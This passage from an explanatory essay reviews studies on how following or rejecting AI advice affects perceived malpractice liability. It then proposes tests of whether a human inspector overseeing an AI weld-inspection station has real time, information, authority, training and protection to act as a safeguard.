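A supervisor who knew these results would have a good reason to agree with the AI. At the weld station, this pressure to agree would make an inspector reluctant to release cases the AI had rejected. That would be good for patients, because releasing cracked rejects was the most dangerous thing the inspector could do. But it would give the inspector no reason to look for cracks the AI had missed. In medicine, the pressure can also lead to unnecessary tests. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists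 find it too risky to disagree with AI, and that patients then go through extra scans and anxiety.

In March 2026, the same group published a test of a possible remedy, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*. In it, 282 people read about the missed brain bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. Some were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Others were told that the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it. Of those told about one reading, 74.7% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 52.9% of those told about two.

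The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the second reading protected only the radiologist. A hospital could adopt second readings for that protection alone, without checking whether they catch more bleeds. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality, the same kind of error as when a cracked case leaves the factory undetected.

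A larger experiment found smaller effects. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed answers from 1,202 American and 1,358 German members of the public and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Everyone read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

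Rejecting a standard dose the AI recommended lowered the average rating by about 0.7 points among Americans and German doctors, and by 0.5 among the German public. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings. The American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an earlier study of 2,000 people. Even the lowest average was above the middle of the scale, so a doctor who departs from an AI's advice is far from certain to lose a lawsuit. Real jurors also hear witnesses and argue with one another, and none of these experiments involved a factory worker.

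Supervisors' own sense of responsibility may match their real control more closely than other people's judgments do. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) that ended in a drone crash, people who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to the crash, than people who had one. An inspector without real power may therefore feel little responsibility, even if others would later assign them a lot.

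### Testing the inspector's job

The supplier can run five tests of whether its inspector has real control. The first is whether the inspector has enough time. Fourteen seconds a case is too little for a careful look, but an inspector who rechecked only the doubtful cases would have a minute for each.

The inspector also needs the right information, especially notice of any process change and a list of the changes that impair the AI's performance. If the station shows the AI's score at all, it should do so only after the inspector has recorded a verdict. The mock jurors viewed a radiologist more favorably when the radiologist had made a judgment before seeing the AI's result.

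Written procedures can overstate an inspector's authority to stop the station, so the supplier should test it with a drill. A manager could send through some harmless cases with the wrong finish and time how long the station takes to stop. If the inspector notices at once but spends half an hour looking for someone to approve the stop, another 125 cases will go through in the meantime.

Training should include the AI's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who have practised on a system's errors can become better at spotting them later. The supplier could save every crack the AI is known to have missed for use in practice. The work also has to hold a person's attention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends stimulating tasks and some independence. An inspector who examines doubtful cases and helps investigate failures would have more of both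 than one who only watches welds go by.

Finally, the inspector needs protection after stopping the line over a false alarm. A ten-minute stop delays about 42 cases, together worth about $830. On the figures used for negligence, catching a change like the new polish early would save patients about $1.45 million, enough to pay for more than 1,700 such stops. But inspectors will be reluctant to stop the line if every stop counts against the output target, so the supplier should take stopped time out of the target. It should also keep the paperwork short, because Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to justify every override in a report may decide not to override. A device maker could also ask its suppliers to promise inspectors the same protection from penalties that EU law gives the person responsible for regulatory compliance.

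If the job fails any of these tests, the supplier should either change it or stop describing the inspector as a safeguard. In the second case, the batch record should name the people who approved the AI's error limit and the latest process change. An investigator would then start with the people who could have prevented the escape.
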